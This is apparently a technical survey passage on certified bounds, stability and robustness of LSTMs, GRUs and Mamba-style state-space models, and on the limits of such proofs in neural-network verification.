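Lim and Yoon (2026), in *Naju*, write the LSTM's update as

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

where c is the memory cell, o is a third gate and h is the output that the network's gates read at the next step. The output always lies between −1 and 1. The cell does not, because f and i are separate gates and can both be close to 1. If the candidate is also close to 1, the cell grows by almost 1 at every step and can approach 1,000 after 1,000 steps. It cannot grow faster than that, since neither the gates nor the candidate can exceed 1.

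A large cell value affects the network even though the output barely reflects its size. If the forget gate stays near 1, a cell at 1,000 needs almost 1,000 steps of opposite writes before the output changes noticeably. A verifier also needs a finite range for the cell value c before it can bound the products in the update with lines or planes.

A limit on the forget gate provides that range. If the gate's pre-activation never exceeds a, the gate never exceeds σ(a), where σ is the sigmoid, and so

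|c_t| ≤ σ(a)·|c_(t−1)| + 1

From a zero start, the cell therefore stays below the sum of the series 1 + σ(a) + σ(a)² + …, which is

1/(1 − σ(a)) = 1 + e^a

This limit is about 56 for a = 4 and about 2,980 for a = 8. It holds for any number of steps, and the interval from −(1 + e^a) to 1 + e^a is invariant.

If the inputs are bounded, the number a can be computed from the weights. The forget gate's pre-activation depends on the inputs and on the output h, which the tanh and the output gate keep between −1 and 1 however large the cell is. The absolute values of the weights therefore give a limit on the pre-activation, as they do for a plain tanh neuron. The neuron in the earlier example had a pre-activation of at most 2.3. As a forget gate, it would keep its cell below 11. Raising its bias from 0.1 to 1 would raise the cell's limit to about 25.5. Without a limit on the inputs, there may be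 no such number a, and the cell then has no fixed bound, whereas a GRU's state stays in its box for every input.

The bound can be loose because it assumes that the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate all reach their extremes at every step. The same input drives all three, and it may not be able to push them all to their extremes at once. An invariant set that takes the weights into account could be smaller.

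If an LSTM's two gates always added up to 1, its update would be an average and the limit would be 1 again. But Lim and Yoon show that using a single gate for both operations forces a tradeoff, because the share of the old value that the network keeps and the strength with which it writes add up to at most 1. Keeping half of a stored value for 1,000 steps requires keeping about 0.9993 of it at each step, which leaves a write strength of at most 0.0007 during that time. The gate can still open fully at a later step and overwrite the value, but it cannot keep the old value and add a strong new one at the same step.

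The paper's own model, Naju, is a state-space model with separate gates. Its state is bounded only if the gates' pre-activations and the written values are bounded, as in an LSTM. In tests at 2,048 steps, four times the training length, Naju scored 0.99 for retaining stored values and 0.89 for overwriting old ones, compared with 0.62 and 0.77 for Mamba. Separate gates alone do not explain this result, because xLSTM also has them and scored 1.00 for retaining and 0.73 for overwriting.

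### Limiting the multiplier or the stored value

Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Self-Modulating Quantum Fast-Weight Programmers with Bounded Memory Gates*, give an example of a bounded function that stops one kind of growth and allows another. Their memory consists of the adjustable parameters of a quantum circuit, which a classical network rewrites at every step. In one version, each parameter θ changes as

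θ_t = m_t·θ_(t−1) + d_t

where the classical network computes both the multiplier m_t and the new term d_t from the input. In the original design, the multiplier had no limit. A multiplier of 1.5 at each of 64 steps would make a stored value about 190 billion times as large.

Peng and colleagues passed the multiplier through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1 but still lets it reverse a value's sign. They compared versions with and without this limit on simulated quantum systems, using input windows of 32 and 64 steps. Training diverged in 7 of the 48 runs without the limit and in none of the 48 with it, though the exact counts may not mean much because each configuration had a single random seed.

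The limit does not bound the memory. Unrolling the update shows only that

|θ_t| ≤ |θ_0| + |d_1| + … + |d_t|

If every new term is 0.5 and the multiplier stays near 1, the parameter can approach 32 after 64 steps. Peng and colleagues point out that any remaining growth comes from adding new terms, not from repeated multiplication. The remedy for the LSTM also works here. If the multiplier's pre-activation has size at most a and no new term exceeds D, the parameter stays below D·(1 + e^(2a))/2 from a zero start, which is about 28·D for a = 2. But the design doesn't limit the pre-activation or the new terms in advance.

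A chaos-free network applies tanh to the stored value. Its gates are separate, as in an LSTM, but the old value and the candidate each contribute at most 1 in magnitude to the new state. In *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that [−2, 2]^n is invariant for every input. The drawback is that tanh shrinks the stored value even when the forget gate is almost fully open.

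### When gated networks forget

These limits apply to a single run. If two runs have different states, their gates differ too, so a proof that the runs approach each other must also bound the effect of the gates.

De Carli and colleagues derive a condition for the minimal gated unit that holds for inputs between −1 and 1. Let ‖R‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix R. Let R_g and R_z be the recurrent weights of the candidate and the gate, s the largest value the gate can take according to its weights, and q the same for the candidate. Incremental input-to-state stability, the form of forgetting defined in the previous section, then follows if

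s + s²‖R_g‖ + ¼‖R_z‖·(s‖R_g‖ + q + 1) < 1

The first term covers the difference that the network carries over directly, since 1 − z is also at most s. The second covers the difference that reaches the new state through the candidate, where the gate multiplies it twice. The third arises because the two runs have different gate values, and its factor of ¼ is the sigmoid's maximum slope. The proof therefore uses both the ranges and the slopes of the activation functions.

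For example, a single unit's gate might have an input weight of 0.5 and a recurrent weight of 0.2, and its candidate might have weights of 1 and 0.2. Without biases, the left-hand side is 0.86, so every step removes at least 14% of the difference between two runs with the same inputs. With a gate bias of 1, the left-hand side rises to 1.09 and the proof fails, although the unit may still forget its starting state.

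A gate bias of 1 is a standard starting value for training. De Carli and colleagues say that the usual starting weights are likely to violate the condition. With the defaults they list, a violation is certain. The recurrent matrices start out orthogonal, so the absolute values in each row add up to at least 1. With the bias included, s is at least 0.88, and the first two terms alone add up to at least 1.66.

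They therefore propose three ways to bring training towards stable networks:

- **Penalty.** The loss function includes a term that grows with the violation.
- **Warm start.** Before training begins, an optimiser moves the starting weights to values that meet the condition.
- **Projection.** After every training step, the program shrinks the rows of R_g until ‖R_g‖ is below 1.

The projection guarantees only a weaker property, input-to-state stability. This means that the starting state's effect on the state's size fades and that small inputs and biases eventually produce a small state. To get the stronger property, De Carli and colleagues also check the full condition during training and save only networks that meet it. In their experiments, they always found such a network.

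Chaos-free networks have input-to-state stability for all weights, because their forget gate stays below some s < 1 when the inputs are bounded. For two runs to approach each other, De Carli and colleagues again need a condition on the weights:

s + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖·q < 1

where R_f and R_i are the recurrent weights of the two gates. All the chaos-free networks they trained without a penalty violated it.

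Removing the recurrent weights of both gates makes the gates depend only on the layer's input, and the condition reduces to s < 1, which is always true. On a simulated chemical reactor, this decoupled-gate network reached a fit of 95.6%, compared with 96.1% for the chaos-free network and 96.5% for an LSTM trained with a stability penalty. On a simulated system of four tanks, it reached 92.6%, compared with 94.0% for the chaos-free network. Guaranteed forgetting therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on these two tasks, which both involve systems that settle down by themselves.

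The guarantee has no fixed rate. If the forget gate's pre-activation can reach 8, the proof shows only that the difference between two runs halves about every 2,070 steps. The small number that sets this rate, 1 − σ(a), also determines the size limit of the LSTM cell. Earlier conditions by Bonassi and colleagues for GRUs and by Terzi and colleagues for LSTMs also depend on the weights. De Carli and colleagues note that training needs a penalty to meet those conditions.

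### Linear state-space models

A linear state-space model updates its state as h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t. The recurrence has no activation function to limit the state, so whether the state stays bounded depends on the matrix A. If the spectral radius of A is below 1, bounded inputs keep the state bounded, but if it is above 1, a disturbance can grow exponentially.

In return, the worst case is easy to compute exactly. Suppose the model outputs a score C·h_T and every entry of every input can change by at most δ. Each past input contributes to the score separately, so the largest possible change is

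δ·(‖CB‖ + ‖CAB‖ + … + ‖CA^(T−1)B‖)

where ‖·‖ here adds up the absolute values of a row. The sum converges when the spectral radius is below 1 and then gives a bound for unlimited horizons.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small classifier of this kind, which reads a comment one word-piece at a time and decides whether it is toxic. The method computes boxes from step to step and certifies a decision if the whole range of scores is on the correct side of zero. If ‖A‖, the largest row sum, is below 1, half the width of the state's box never exceeds δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖). Training with a penalty on row sums above 1 raised the share of certified examples from 41% to 59%. The formal result applies only to this small linear model, whose coefficients never change.

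In general, a row sum below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for certification, and the boxes are not exact, although Thapliyal describes both the threshold of 1 and the boxes as exact. If the rotating memory discussed earlier also shrinks its state to 0.9 of its length at every step, its row sum is 1.27 but its spectral radius is 0.9. When the input enters the first entry and the score is that same entry, the exact formula limits the change in the score to 6.3δ for any number of steps, but the boxes allow more than 300,000δ after 50 steps because of the wrapping effect. Certification in Thapliyal's experiments may have changed sharply at a row sum of 1 because the matrices start training near 0.9 times the identity, where boxes lose little precision.

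In a selective model, the transition matrix changes with the input, so the spectral radius of each matrix is no longer enough to show that the model forgets. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5) both have a spectral radius of 0.5. A model that used only one of them would forget, but a model that alternates between them can make its state about 4.5 times as large every two steps. Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1, so multiplying the state by them can't make it larger.

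*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes proving the stability of Mamba-based controllers as non-trivial because the network combines convolutions, time-varying steps, linear recurrences and products of neural network outputs. The paper outlines how to bound the Lipschitz constant of each part but leaves the full stability analysis to later work.

### The selective cell as an average

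Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, carry out such an analysis for individual Mamba blocks. Because the transition matrix is diagonal, the recurrence splits into many separate memories of one number each, which they call cells. At each step, the network computes a timescale Δ_t > 0 from the input. A short timescale keeps most of the old value and a long one replaces it. With a fixed decay rate λ > 0, the cell updates as

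h_t = k_t·h_(t−1) + (1 − k_t)·c_t, where k_t = e^(−λΔ_t)

The value c_t is B_t·u_t/λ, where the network computes both B_t and u_t from the input. Since k_t lies between 0 and 1, the new state is a weighted average, as in a GRU. If c_t never exceeds M in size and the state starts within M, the state stays within M. Humphries and Midgley credit this invariant to Horbatko, who states it for a Mamba channel in *Sessa* (2026). They note that it also follows from a bound by Cao and colleagues for cells that start at zero.

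In a GRU, tanh limits the candidate, but here c_t is a product with no tanh around it, and its limit comes from the layer normalisation at the start of the block. Before the learned rescaling, no entry of a normalised 64-entry vector can exceed √63, or about 7.9, whatever the original input. Humphries and Midgley use interval arithmetic to carry this limit through the layers that compute B_t and u_t, which gives every cell an M that holds for all inputs.

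Keeping the gate as a single variable matters here too. Ordinary interval arithmetic, applied to the recurrence instead, converged to boxes about 95 times as wide as the invariant.

The released Mamba code uses a slightly different update, which multiplies c_t by λΔ_t/(1 − k_t). This factor is close to 1 for short timescales but grows without limit for long ones, so the invariant requires an upper limit on the timescale.

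### Measuring timescales by their ratio

To bound sensitivity, Humphries and Midgley compare two runs whose inputs differ slightly. This difference changes both c_t and the timescale, and the effect on the timescale makes sensitivity hard to bound.

Cao and colleagues, in *A control-theoretic view of Mamba on stability and robustness* (2026), measure the change in the timescale by subtraction. According to Humphries and Midgley, Cao and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the sequence length unless the timescale has a positive lower limit. When λΔ_t is 0.0001, the cell replaces only about 0.01% of its state at each step, so old errors hardly fade. Yet a change of 0.01 in λΔ_t would move k_t by about 99.5 times the weight the cell gives to its new value, and if every step can add an error of this size, the errors accumulate.

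Humphries and Midgley measure the change by division instead. They assume that the two timescales differ by at most a factor of e^ρ at every step. Writing k′_t for the second run, they prove that

|k_t − k′_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)·(1 − k_t)

The error a step can add now shrinks with the weight of the new value. For ρ = 0.1, the error never exceeds about 10.5% of that weight, however short the timescale.

The rest of the proof resembles the one for the invariant. With primes for the second run, the difference between the states is

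h_t − h′_t = k_t(h_(t−1) − h′_(t−1)) + (1 − k_t)(c_t − c′_t) + (k_t − k′_t)(h′_(t−1) − c′_t)

Let η be the largest difference between c_t and c′_t. Both h′ and c′ lie between −M and M, so the last bracket is at most 2M in size. Putting in the bound on k_t − k′_t gives

|h_t − h′_t| ≤ k_t·|h_(t−1) − h′_(t−1)| + (1 − k_t)·E, with E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

The right-hand side is again a weighted average, so two runs that start together never get further apart than E. For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.02 at any sequence length. New errors shrink in proportion whenever forgetting slows down, so this proof, unlike those based on a fixed contraction rate, doesn't require k_t to stay below some number less than 1.

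To find out how tight the bound is, Humphries and Midgley constructed a bad case. The second run's c′_t alternates between M and −M. Its timescale is always too short when c′_t is M and too long when c′_t is −M, so it takes in too little of one value and too much of the other. As the timescales get shorter, the gap between the runs approaches

η + 2M·tanh(ρ/2)

For small ρ and η = 0, this is about half of E. Any bound that uses only M, η and ρ must be at least this large, so no such bound can improve on E by more than a factor of e^ρ + 1, which is about 2 when ρ is small.

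A gradient search over pairs of runs, started from 64 random sequences, found no larger gap and came within 0.4% of the constructed value on runs of at least 300 steps. At those lengths, the certification gap for a single cell was 2.0 at ρ = 0.01 and 2.8 at ρ = 0.6. The search supports the guess that the constructed case is the worst case, but Humphries and Midgley have not proved it.

The theorem requires a diagonal transition matrix with real entries between 0 and 1. It therefore does not cover Mamba-3, whose state update uses complex numbers.

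### Bounded and softplus timescales

Humphries and Midgley then trained two small models on one day of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each model read 100 consecutive updates of the order book (the list of open buy and sell orders) and predicted the price change over the next 100 updates. Each model had two Mamba blocks with 2,048 cells per block.

The models differed in how they computed the timescale from its pre-activation z. One used a sigmoid to keep it between 0.001 and 0.1. The other used softplus, log(1 + e^z), as Mamba does. Softplus is always positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero. At z = −48, it is about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹.

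For each channel, the verifier computed the smallest timescale that its intervals allowed. In the first model, these certified lower limits were all close to 10⁻³. In the softplus model, the smallest was about 10⁻²¹. The verifier cannot exclude a timescale that small, but the network may never use one.

The table gives each block's certified sensitivity, which is the largest change in an output per unit of change in the normalised input. The subtraction-based bounds use the same calculation, with a bound like that of Cao and colleagues in each cell.

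| Timescale | Block | Ratio-based bound, any length | Subtraction-based bound at 5,000 steps | Subtraction-based bound with the lower limit, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | first | 9.3 million | 539 times as large | 23 times as large |
| Bounded | second | 6.1 million | 538 times as large | 22 times as large |
| Softplus | first | 18.5 million | 19,500 times as large | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ times as large |
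| Softplus | second | 14.6 million | 19,700 times as large | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ times as large |

With bounded timescales, the subtraction-based bound was tighter for only about the first eight steps. Its final ratio of 22 or 23 mostly reflects the designers' choice to let the timescale vary by a factor of 100. With softplus, the subtraction-based bound was looser at every length. The lower limit of 10⁻²¹ stops the bound's growth only after far more steps than any real sequence has.

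A designer who wants a provable bound can thus either limit the timescale or measure it by ratios. The ratio method works for both functions. The experiment included only one training run for each function, so it does not show which function makes a better or less sensitive model.

### From one cell to a whole block

A sensitivity bound of 9.3 million is too large to be useful in practice, because it allows a change of one millionth in the normalised input to move the block's output by about 9. The bound does not depend on length, but it is far above any sensitivity that tests have found.

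Humphries and Midgley attacked each block by gradient ascent on four held-out sequences at lengths of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps. No attack exceeded a certificate, and the certificates were 3.06 × 10⁵ to 3.23 × 10⁶ times the largest sensitivity the attacks found. In the attacks on the first block with bounded timescales, a change of one millionth moved the output by at most about 0.00003.

The attacks support the claim that sensitivity does not grow in proportion to length. As length increased from 10 to 5,000 steps, the largest sensitivity found rose by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, while the subtraction-based bound without a lower limit rose at least 445-fold. Some of the rise in the sensitivity found is because longer sequences have more outputs to attack.

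Since the bound for a single cell is within a factor of about 2 to 3 of the worst gap found, most of the looseness must arise elsewhere. To locate it, Humphries and Midgley compared the certified change after each stage of a block with the largest change that random disturbances caused there. For the first block with bounded timescales, the ratios were:

| After this stage | Certified change ÷ largest change from random tests |
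|---|---|
| Input u_t to the cells | 8.2 |
| Coefficient B_t | 134 |
| Target value c_t | 537 |
| Cell state h_t | 15,400 |
| Readout from the cells | 324,000 |
| Block output | 46.5 million |

Over all four blocks, the final gate and output layer together multiplied the ratio by 98 to 147, the recurrence by 18 to 39, and the readout by 14 to 29. Forming c_t from B_t and u_t multiplied it by only 4 to 7.

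These ratios overstate how loose the certificates are because random disturbances rarely produce the worst case. At the output, the certificate is 46.5 million times the random result but at most 3.23 million times the attack result, so the attacks produced changes at least 14 times as large as the random tests did.

The main cause is that every stage assumes the worst values its intervals allow, ignoring that all the stages depend on the same input. The output layer, for example, adds up contributions from 128 channels, and the certificate assumes that all 128 errors are as large as possible and have the same sign. If the errors were of equal size and had random signs, their sum would typically be about 11 times one error instead of 128 times. Similarly, the proof allows the old state and the new target in the recurrence to be 2M apart, where M already comes from wide intervals, although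 they are usually much closer in an actual run.

To test this explanation, Humphries and Midgley computed a second bound around particular inputs. They ran the block on a recorded sequence, used the actual timescales and distances between state and target, and followed a small disturbance through each stage. For disturbances of at most 10⁻⁴, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the attack result. Most of the factor of 300,000 or more therefore comes from covering every possible input, and relatively little from the recurrence or weak attacks.

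When timescales were not measured by their ratio, the local bound changed by at most 0.034%, because once the timescale is known, a limit on the ratio is nearly equivalent to a limit on the difference. Measuring by ratio matters only when the proof has to cover unseen inputs.

Both kinds of bound apply to a single block and to changes in its normalised input, so a bound for the raw input would also have to account for layer normalisation. In the blocks with bounded timescales, normalisation magnified small changes by a factor of at most 3.9 on recorded inputs, but by about 653 when all the input's entries were equal. A certificate for all inputs would have to use at least the larger factor, and each of a model's two blocks would add its own factor.

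## What a proof leaves out

Every certificate applies to a stated property of a particular model and depends on premises, such as the Mamba certificates' restriction to normalised inputs. It also usually comes from a program that uses finite-precision arithmetic. If the property, model, premises or arithmetic don't match the system in use, that system can misbehave even though the proof is correct. A test that runs the system itself can expose the mismatch.

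### The property

A bound on the hidden state does not show that the output is correct. *ATMA* (Akbar, 2026) describes a 378-million-parameter language model that combines attention with a recurrent memory. In controlled tests, the size of the memory's state stayed flat as the text got longer, but the model became worse at finding information in the text. Akbar hid a five-token answer in PDF documents and measured the share of its tokens that the model predicted correctly when given the answer's earlier tokens. That share fell from 98.6% at about 2,000 tokens to 0.3% at 256,000.

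Robustness proofs can also leave out relevant changes, such as a delay in the input. Suppose an input sequence alternates between 1 and −1. A recording that starts one step late contains the same signal, but every entry differs by 2, so a proof for changes of up to 0.1 per entry doesn't cover it. Widening the limit to 2 would include the delayed recording, but also every other sequence whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The proof would then succeed only if the classifier put all of these sequences in the same class. A tester can check the delay directly by running the network on the delayed recording.

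One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues uses a set closer to the changes people care about. Its classifier has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generate reworded versions of each question, and a language model turns each version into a vector of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains these vectors. A rewording the designers did not think of may still fall outside the box, and people can find such cases by writing new questions.

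### The model

That proof covers only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, and not the language model that produces the vectors. Other proofs replace part of the system with a learned approximation. In another of the competition's benchmarks, the verifier checks a Lyapunov condition for a drone controller, but the benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's motion.

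A proof about a model carries over to the real system only with a bound on the mismatch between them. Suppose that the real update differs from the model's by at most e at every state, and that the model's update multiplies the distance between two states by at most a. If both start in the same state, then after t steps the real state s_t and the model's state ŝ_t satisfy

‖s_t − ŝ_t‖ ≤ e·(1 + a + … + a^(t−1))

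The total depends heavily on a, as a verifier's own slack does. For e = 0.01 and 20 steps, it is 0.09 if a is 0.9 and 0.57 if a is 1.1. Enlarging the model's reachable sets by this total gives a worst-case guarantee for the real system. Proving a value for e is difficult because measurements at sampled states may miss the largest mismatch.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) face this difficulty with controllers that act on camera images in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. Their networks are not recurrent but run in a recurrent loop, in which the state determines the image, the controller turns the image into an action, and the action changes the state. Since no formula describes the camera, the researchers trained a decoder network to produce a 96-by-96-pixel image from the physical state. Earlier image generators also took random inputs with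 no physical meaning, so nobody knew what range of them a verifier should allow. With the deterministic decoder, the verifier needs only the range of states.

A revised version of the paper divides the starting states into boxes and gives each box one of three labels:

- **Satisfying:** the computed bounds show that every run from the box meets the requirement.
- **Violating:** the bounds show that every run from the box breaks it.
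- **Unknown:** the bounds are too loose to show either.

The verifier splits unknown boxes and checks the pieces until time runs out. After 400 seconds, about 1% of the starting set was still unknown for a car climbing a hill and 4% for a pendulum. For two systems with four uncertain quantities, 8% was still unknown after 800 seconds for a pole on a cart and 56% for a braking system. The verifier uses simulated runs to help choose which box to check next and where to split it. The labels come only from the bounds, so a misleading simulation wastes time but cannot produce a false label.

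All three labels describe the loop with the decoder in place of the camera. The original version of the paper used conformal prediction to extend the results to the real system, which the revised version leaves for future work. Geng and colleagues ran both loops from the same random starting states and recorded the largest distance between them in each run. From these distances they computed a limit that the largest distance in a new run would stay within with 95% probability, and they enlarged the final reachable set by that amount.

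For the pole on a cart, the limit was 0.093 radians. The pole had to end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of vertical, so the model's own bound had to stay within 0.116 radians, about 6.7 degrees. The share of successful boxes that the verifier could certify fell from 85% to 13%. For the car, the share fell only from 96% to 94%, because errors in that system grow more slowly.

This step turns a claim about every starting state into one about most starting states drawn from the same distribution. It also supports only claims about the end of a run, because Geng and colleagues did not enlarge the sets for earlier steps. As a check, they ran 100 starting states from each box through the loop with the original camera images and found no failures in the boxes the verifier had certified. These images came from standard simulators, so a physical camera could add a further mismatch.

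### The premises

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. This check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that a trained network meets those premises. ATMA is a clear example of this limit.

ATMA's recurrent memory is a matrix M_t that stores a value v_t under a key k_t. The update is

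M_t = γ_t·M_(t−1)·(I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + β_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

The bracket erases some or all of what the memory held under the key, the last term writes the new value, and the retention gate γ_t fades everything else. Suppose that every key has length 1, no value is longer than V, β_t lies between 0 and 1, and γ_t never exceeds some γ̄ below 1. The bracket then cannot enlarge the memory, so

‖M_t‖ ≤ γ̄·‖M_(t−1)‖ + V

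If the memory starts at zero, it therefore never exceeds V/(1 − γ̄), which is 50 for V = 1 and γ̄ = 0.98.

Lean checked only the induction, which shows that the memory stays bounded if every update obeys a one-step inequality of this kind. Akbar derives that inequality by hand from the conditions on the keys, values and gates. Neither argument shows that a trained model's retention gate stays below a fixed number less than 1.

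The condition on the keys holds by design. Another common normalisation would break it by giving each key a squared length of 128. With β_t = 0.5, the bracket would then multiply the part of the memory stored under that key by 1 − 64 = −63. When Akbar tested this version, the memory diverged.

A second proof concerns ATMA's attention, which scores every earlier token for relevance. Among many irrelevant tokens, a few will score highly by chance, and the highest of these scores rises with the number of tokens n. Each attention head therefore learns a threshold that rises too:

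threshold = b + s·√ln(n + 1)

If irrelevant scores average zero, and large ones are no more likely than the bounds for a normal distribution with standard deviation v allow, then the expected number of irrelevant scores above the threshold is at most n·exp(−threshold²/(2v²)). With n = 256,000 irrelevant tokens, v = 1 and b = 0, this limit is 506 if s is 1 and 0.21 if s is 1.5.

Lean checked the sums and inequalities that follow from the assumption about large scores, but not the assumption itself. The proof also assumes that the scores stay a certain distance below the threshold with high probability. Akbar calls the result a "machine-checked proof skeleton" and says that the learned conditions need to be audited head by head before anyone can claim that they hold for a trained model.

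Part of this audit can be exact, because b and s are learned numbers stored in the weights. The spread v, however, depends on the input text. Sampled scores can show that an assumed v is too small, but no finite sample can rule out rare, larger scores. The model has 32 attention heads, so if each audit has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing a head, the chance of at least one such error may be as high as 3.2%.

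Every newly trained model needs its own audit. Akbar compared three training runs of a variant without position information. Their prediction losses were nearly equal at 2,000 tokens (2.8126, 2.8128 and 2.8160) but were 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07 at 256,000 tokens. At the longer length, the first model gave the correct next token about 800 times less probability than the third, on geometric average. When Akbar disturbed the first model's internal values, one block magnified the disturbances by a factor of 1.02 at the shorter length and 1.38 at the longer one. Tests at the training length would not have revealed the difference between the runs. Its cause is unknown because the runs did not share a recorded random seed.

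The Mamba certificate is also only partly machine-checked. Humphries and Midgley used Isabelle to check the invariant but not the main sensitivity theorem, and their Python code for the constants is tested but not formally verified.

### The arithmetic

Most proofs treat states and weights as real numbers, but a computer rounds them. Common 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. Rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the network's.

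Outward rounding keeps rounding errors in the verifier's calculations from invalidating its bounds. Suppose a verifier keeps three decimals and is computing an upper limit on 1/3 + 1/3. If it rounds 1/3 to the nearest value, it gets 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.666, which is too low. If it rounds upper limits up and lower limits down, it gets an interval of 0.666 to 0.668, which contains the true sum.

To cover the rounding in the network's own run, the verifier must also add an allowance for every operation the network performs. The developers of PyRAT, one of the competition's entrants, claim floating-point soundness for its calculations on ordinary processors but not on graphics cards.

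A recurrent network rounds at every step, but a proof of contraction limits how much these errors can accumulate. If each update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most 0.9, and rounding moves the state by at most 10⁻⁷ per step, the rounded run stays within 10⁻⁶ of the exact one, however many steps it takes.

The chaotic two-unit network described earlier has no such protection. Its first unit doubles its value a when a is below ½ and otherwise changes it to 2 − 2a. If a starts at exactly 2/3, it stays there, so the claim that a never falls below 0.6 is true in real arithmetic. But a 32-bit number cannot store 2/3 exactly, and the stored value is too large by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This error doubles at every step, and the state reaches exactly 0 at step 25 and stays there, so one run of the program would reveal the failure.

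Such a test applies only to the software and hardware on which it ran, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, faced this problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample outside the allowed set.

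The organisers now require every input to meet its limits exactly, and run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the result cannot be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also rounded, so the classification of borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

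### The verifying program

Bugs in a verifier can produce false proofs. The competition's rules make these hard to detect, because a claimed proof normally counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample.

Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SoundnessBench includes properties with hidden counterexamples that ordinary gradient searches are unlikely to find. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, as ReLU networks, so the correct verdicts are known. By contrast, a benchmark of image transformers omits most cases with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

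These checks don't exercise the code that handles recurrent layers, because the competition's overview of network types lists no recurrent network. The closest benchmarks involve control loops. One combines a controller, the system's motion and a safety certificate into a single feed-forward network, and the verifier checks that one update cannot take the system out of the safe set. This usefully tests invariant proofs, but a tool could pass it and still mishandle an LSTM. The concern is real, because Tran and colleagues found counterexamples to earlier certificates for a recurrent network.

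Users can test a certificate by running the network and comparing the results with the certified bounds. Every run must stay inside the bounds, so a single run outside them proves that something is wrong with the proof, the network file or the arithmetic. ACT, another entrant, makes this comparison automatically.

A stronger safeguard is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Suppose a verifier has to rule out an output y of 16 at step five of the toy network that keeps a running total. It can return the facts y = m + x, m ≤ 12 and x ≤ 3. Together these give y ≤ 15, which a checker can confirm in exact fractions without repeating the search. If a proof splits into many cases, the checker needs such a list for each one and must also confirm that no case is missing.

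This matters more as verifiers become more complicated. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, combines several proof techniques, and its developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A small checker would let users trust its proofs without trusting all of that code. The checker would still have to read the correct network and property.

### Combining tests and proofs

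Most verifiers start with a test. NNV, for example, first simulates a fixed number of inputs. If none breaks the property, it computes a loose reachable set, then a tighter one, and finally an exact one where possible. Testing first doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee, because the proof still covers every allowed input. For networks too large for these methods, NNV also has a mode based on conformal prediction, which gives only a statistical guarantee.

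The first test should include a targeted search. Roy and colleagues tested 39 heat-exchanger models on simulated optical processors. For 11 of the models, none of 1,000 random devices exceeded a 1% error in mean pressure, but a search found a device that did for each of the 11. For most models trained on random devices, the strongest single method was a gradient search of only 30 steps. Further training on a mixture of random devices and devices found by search gave the lowest error under search in all 20 comparisons.

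A proof's premises can also come from measured data. Suppose that the retention gate in a memory like ATMA's never exceeded 0.98 in a large set of recorded runs, and that no stored value is longer than 1. The proof then limits the memory to 50, but the strength of this guarantee depends on how the engineer justifies 0.98.

| Treatment of the limit of 0.98 | Guarantee on the memory's size |
|---|---|
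| Prove it from the weights and the input limits | Worst-case |
| Clip the gate at 0.98 | Worst-case, but for the altered network, whose accuracy needs a new test |
| Check the gate at every step during operation | Worst-case for as long as the check passes |
| Assume it because the recorded runs obeyed it | Statistical, for inputs from the same distribution |

The third option is a run-time monitor, which can check premises that the system can observe at each step, such as the range of an input, the value of a gate, or the distance between a model's prediction and the next measured state. It cannot check ATMA's assumption about irrelevant scores, because that assumption concerns a probability distribution and requires someone to decide which tokens are irrelevant.

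The system must also respond quickly enough when a monitor raises an alarm. If the gate rises above 0.98 and the system takes ten steps to switch to a safe fallback, the memory can grow from 50 to 60 during those steps, assuming the gate never exceeds 1. A worst-case guarantee therefore requires a proof that a memory of 60 is still safe and that the fallback works from there. If the fallback has only been tested, the guarantee after an alarm is again statistical.
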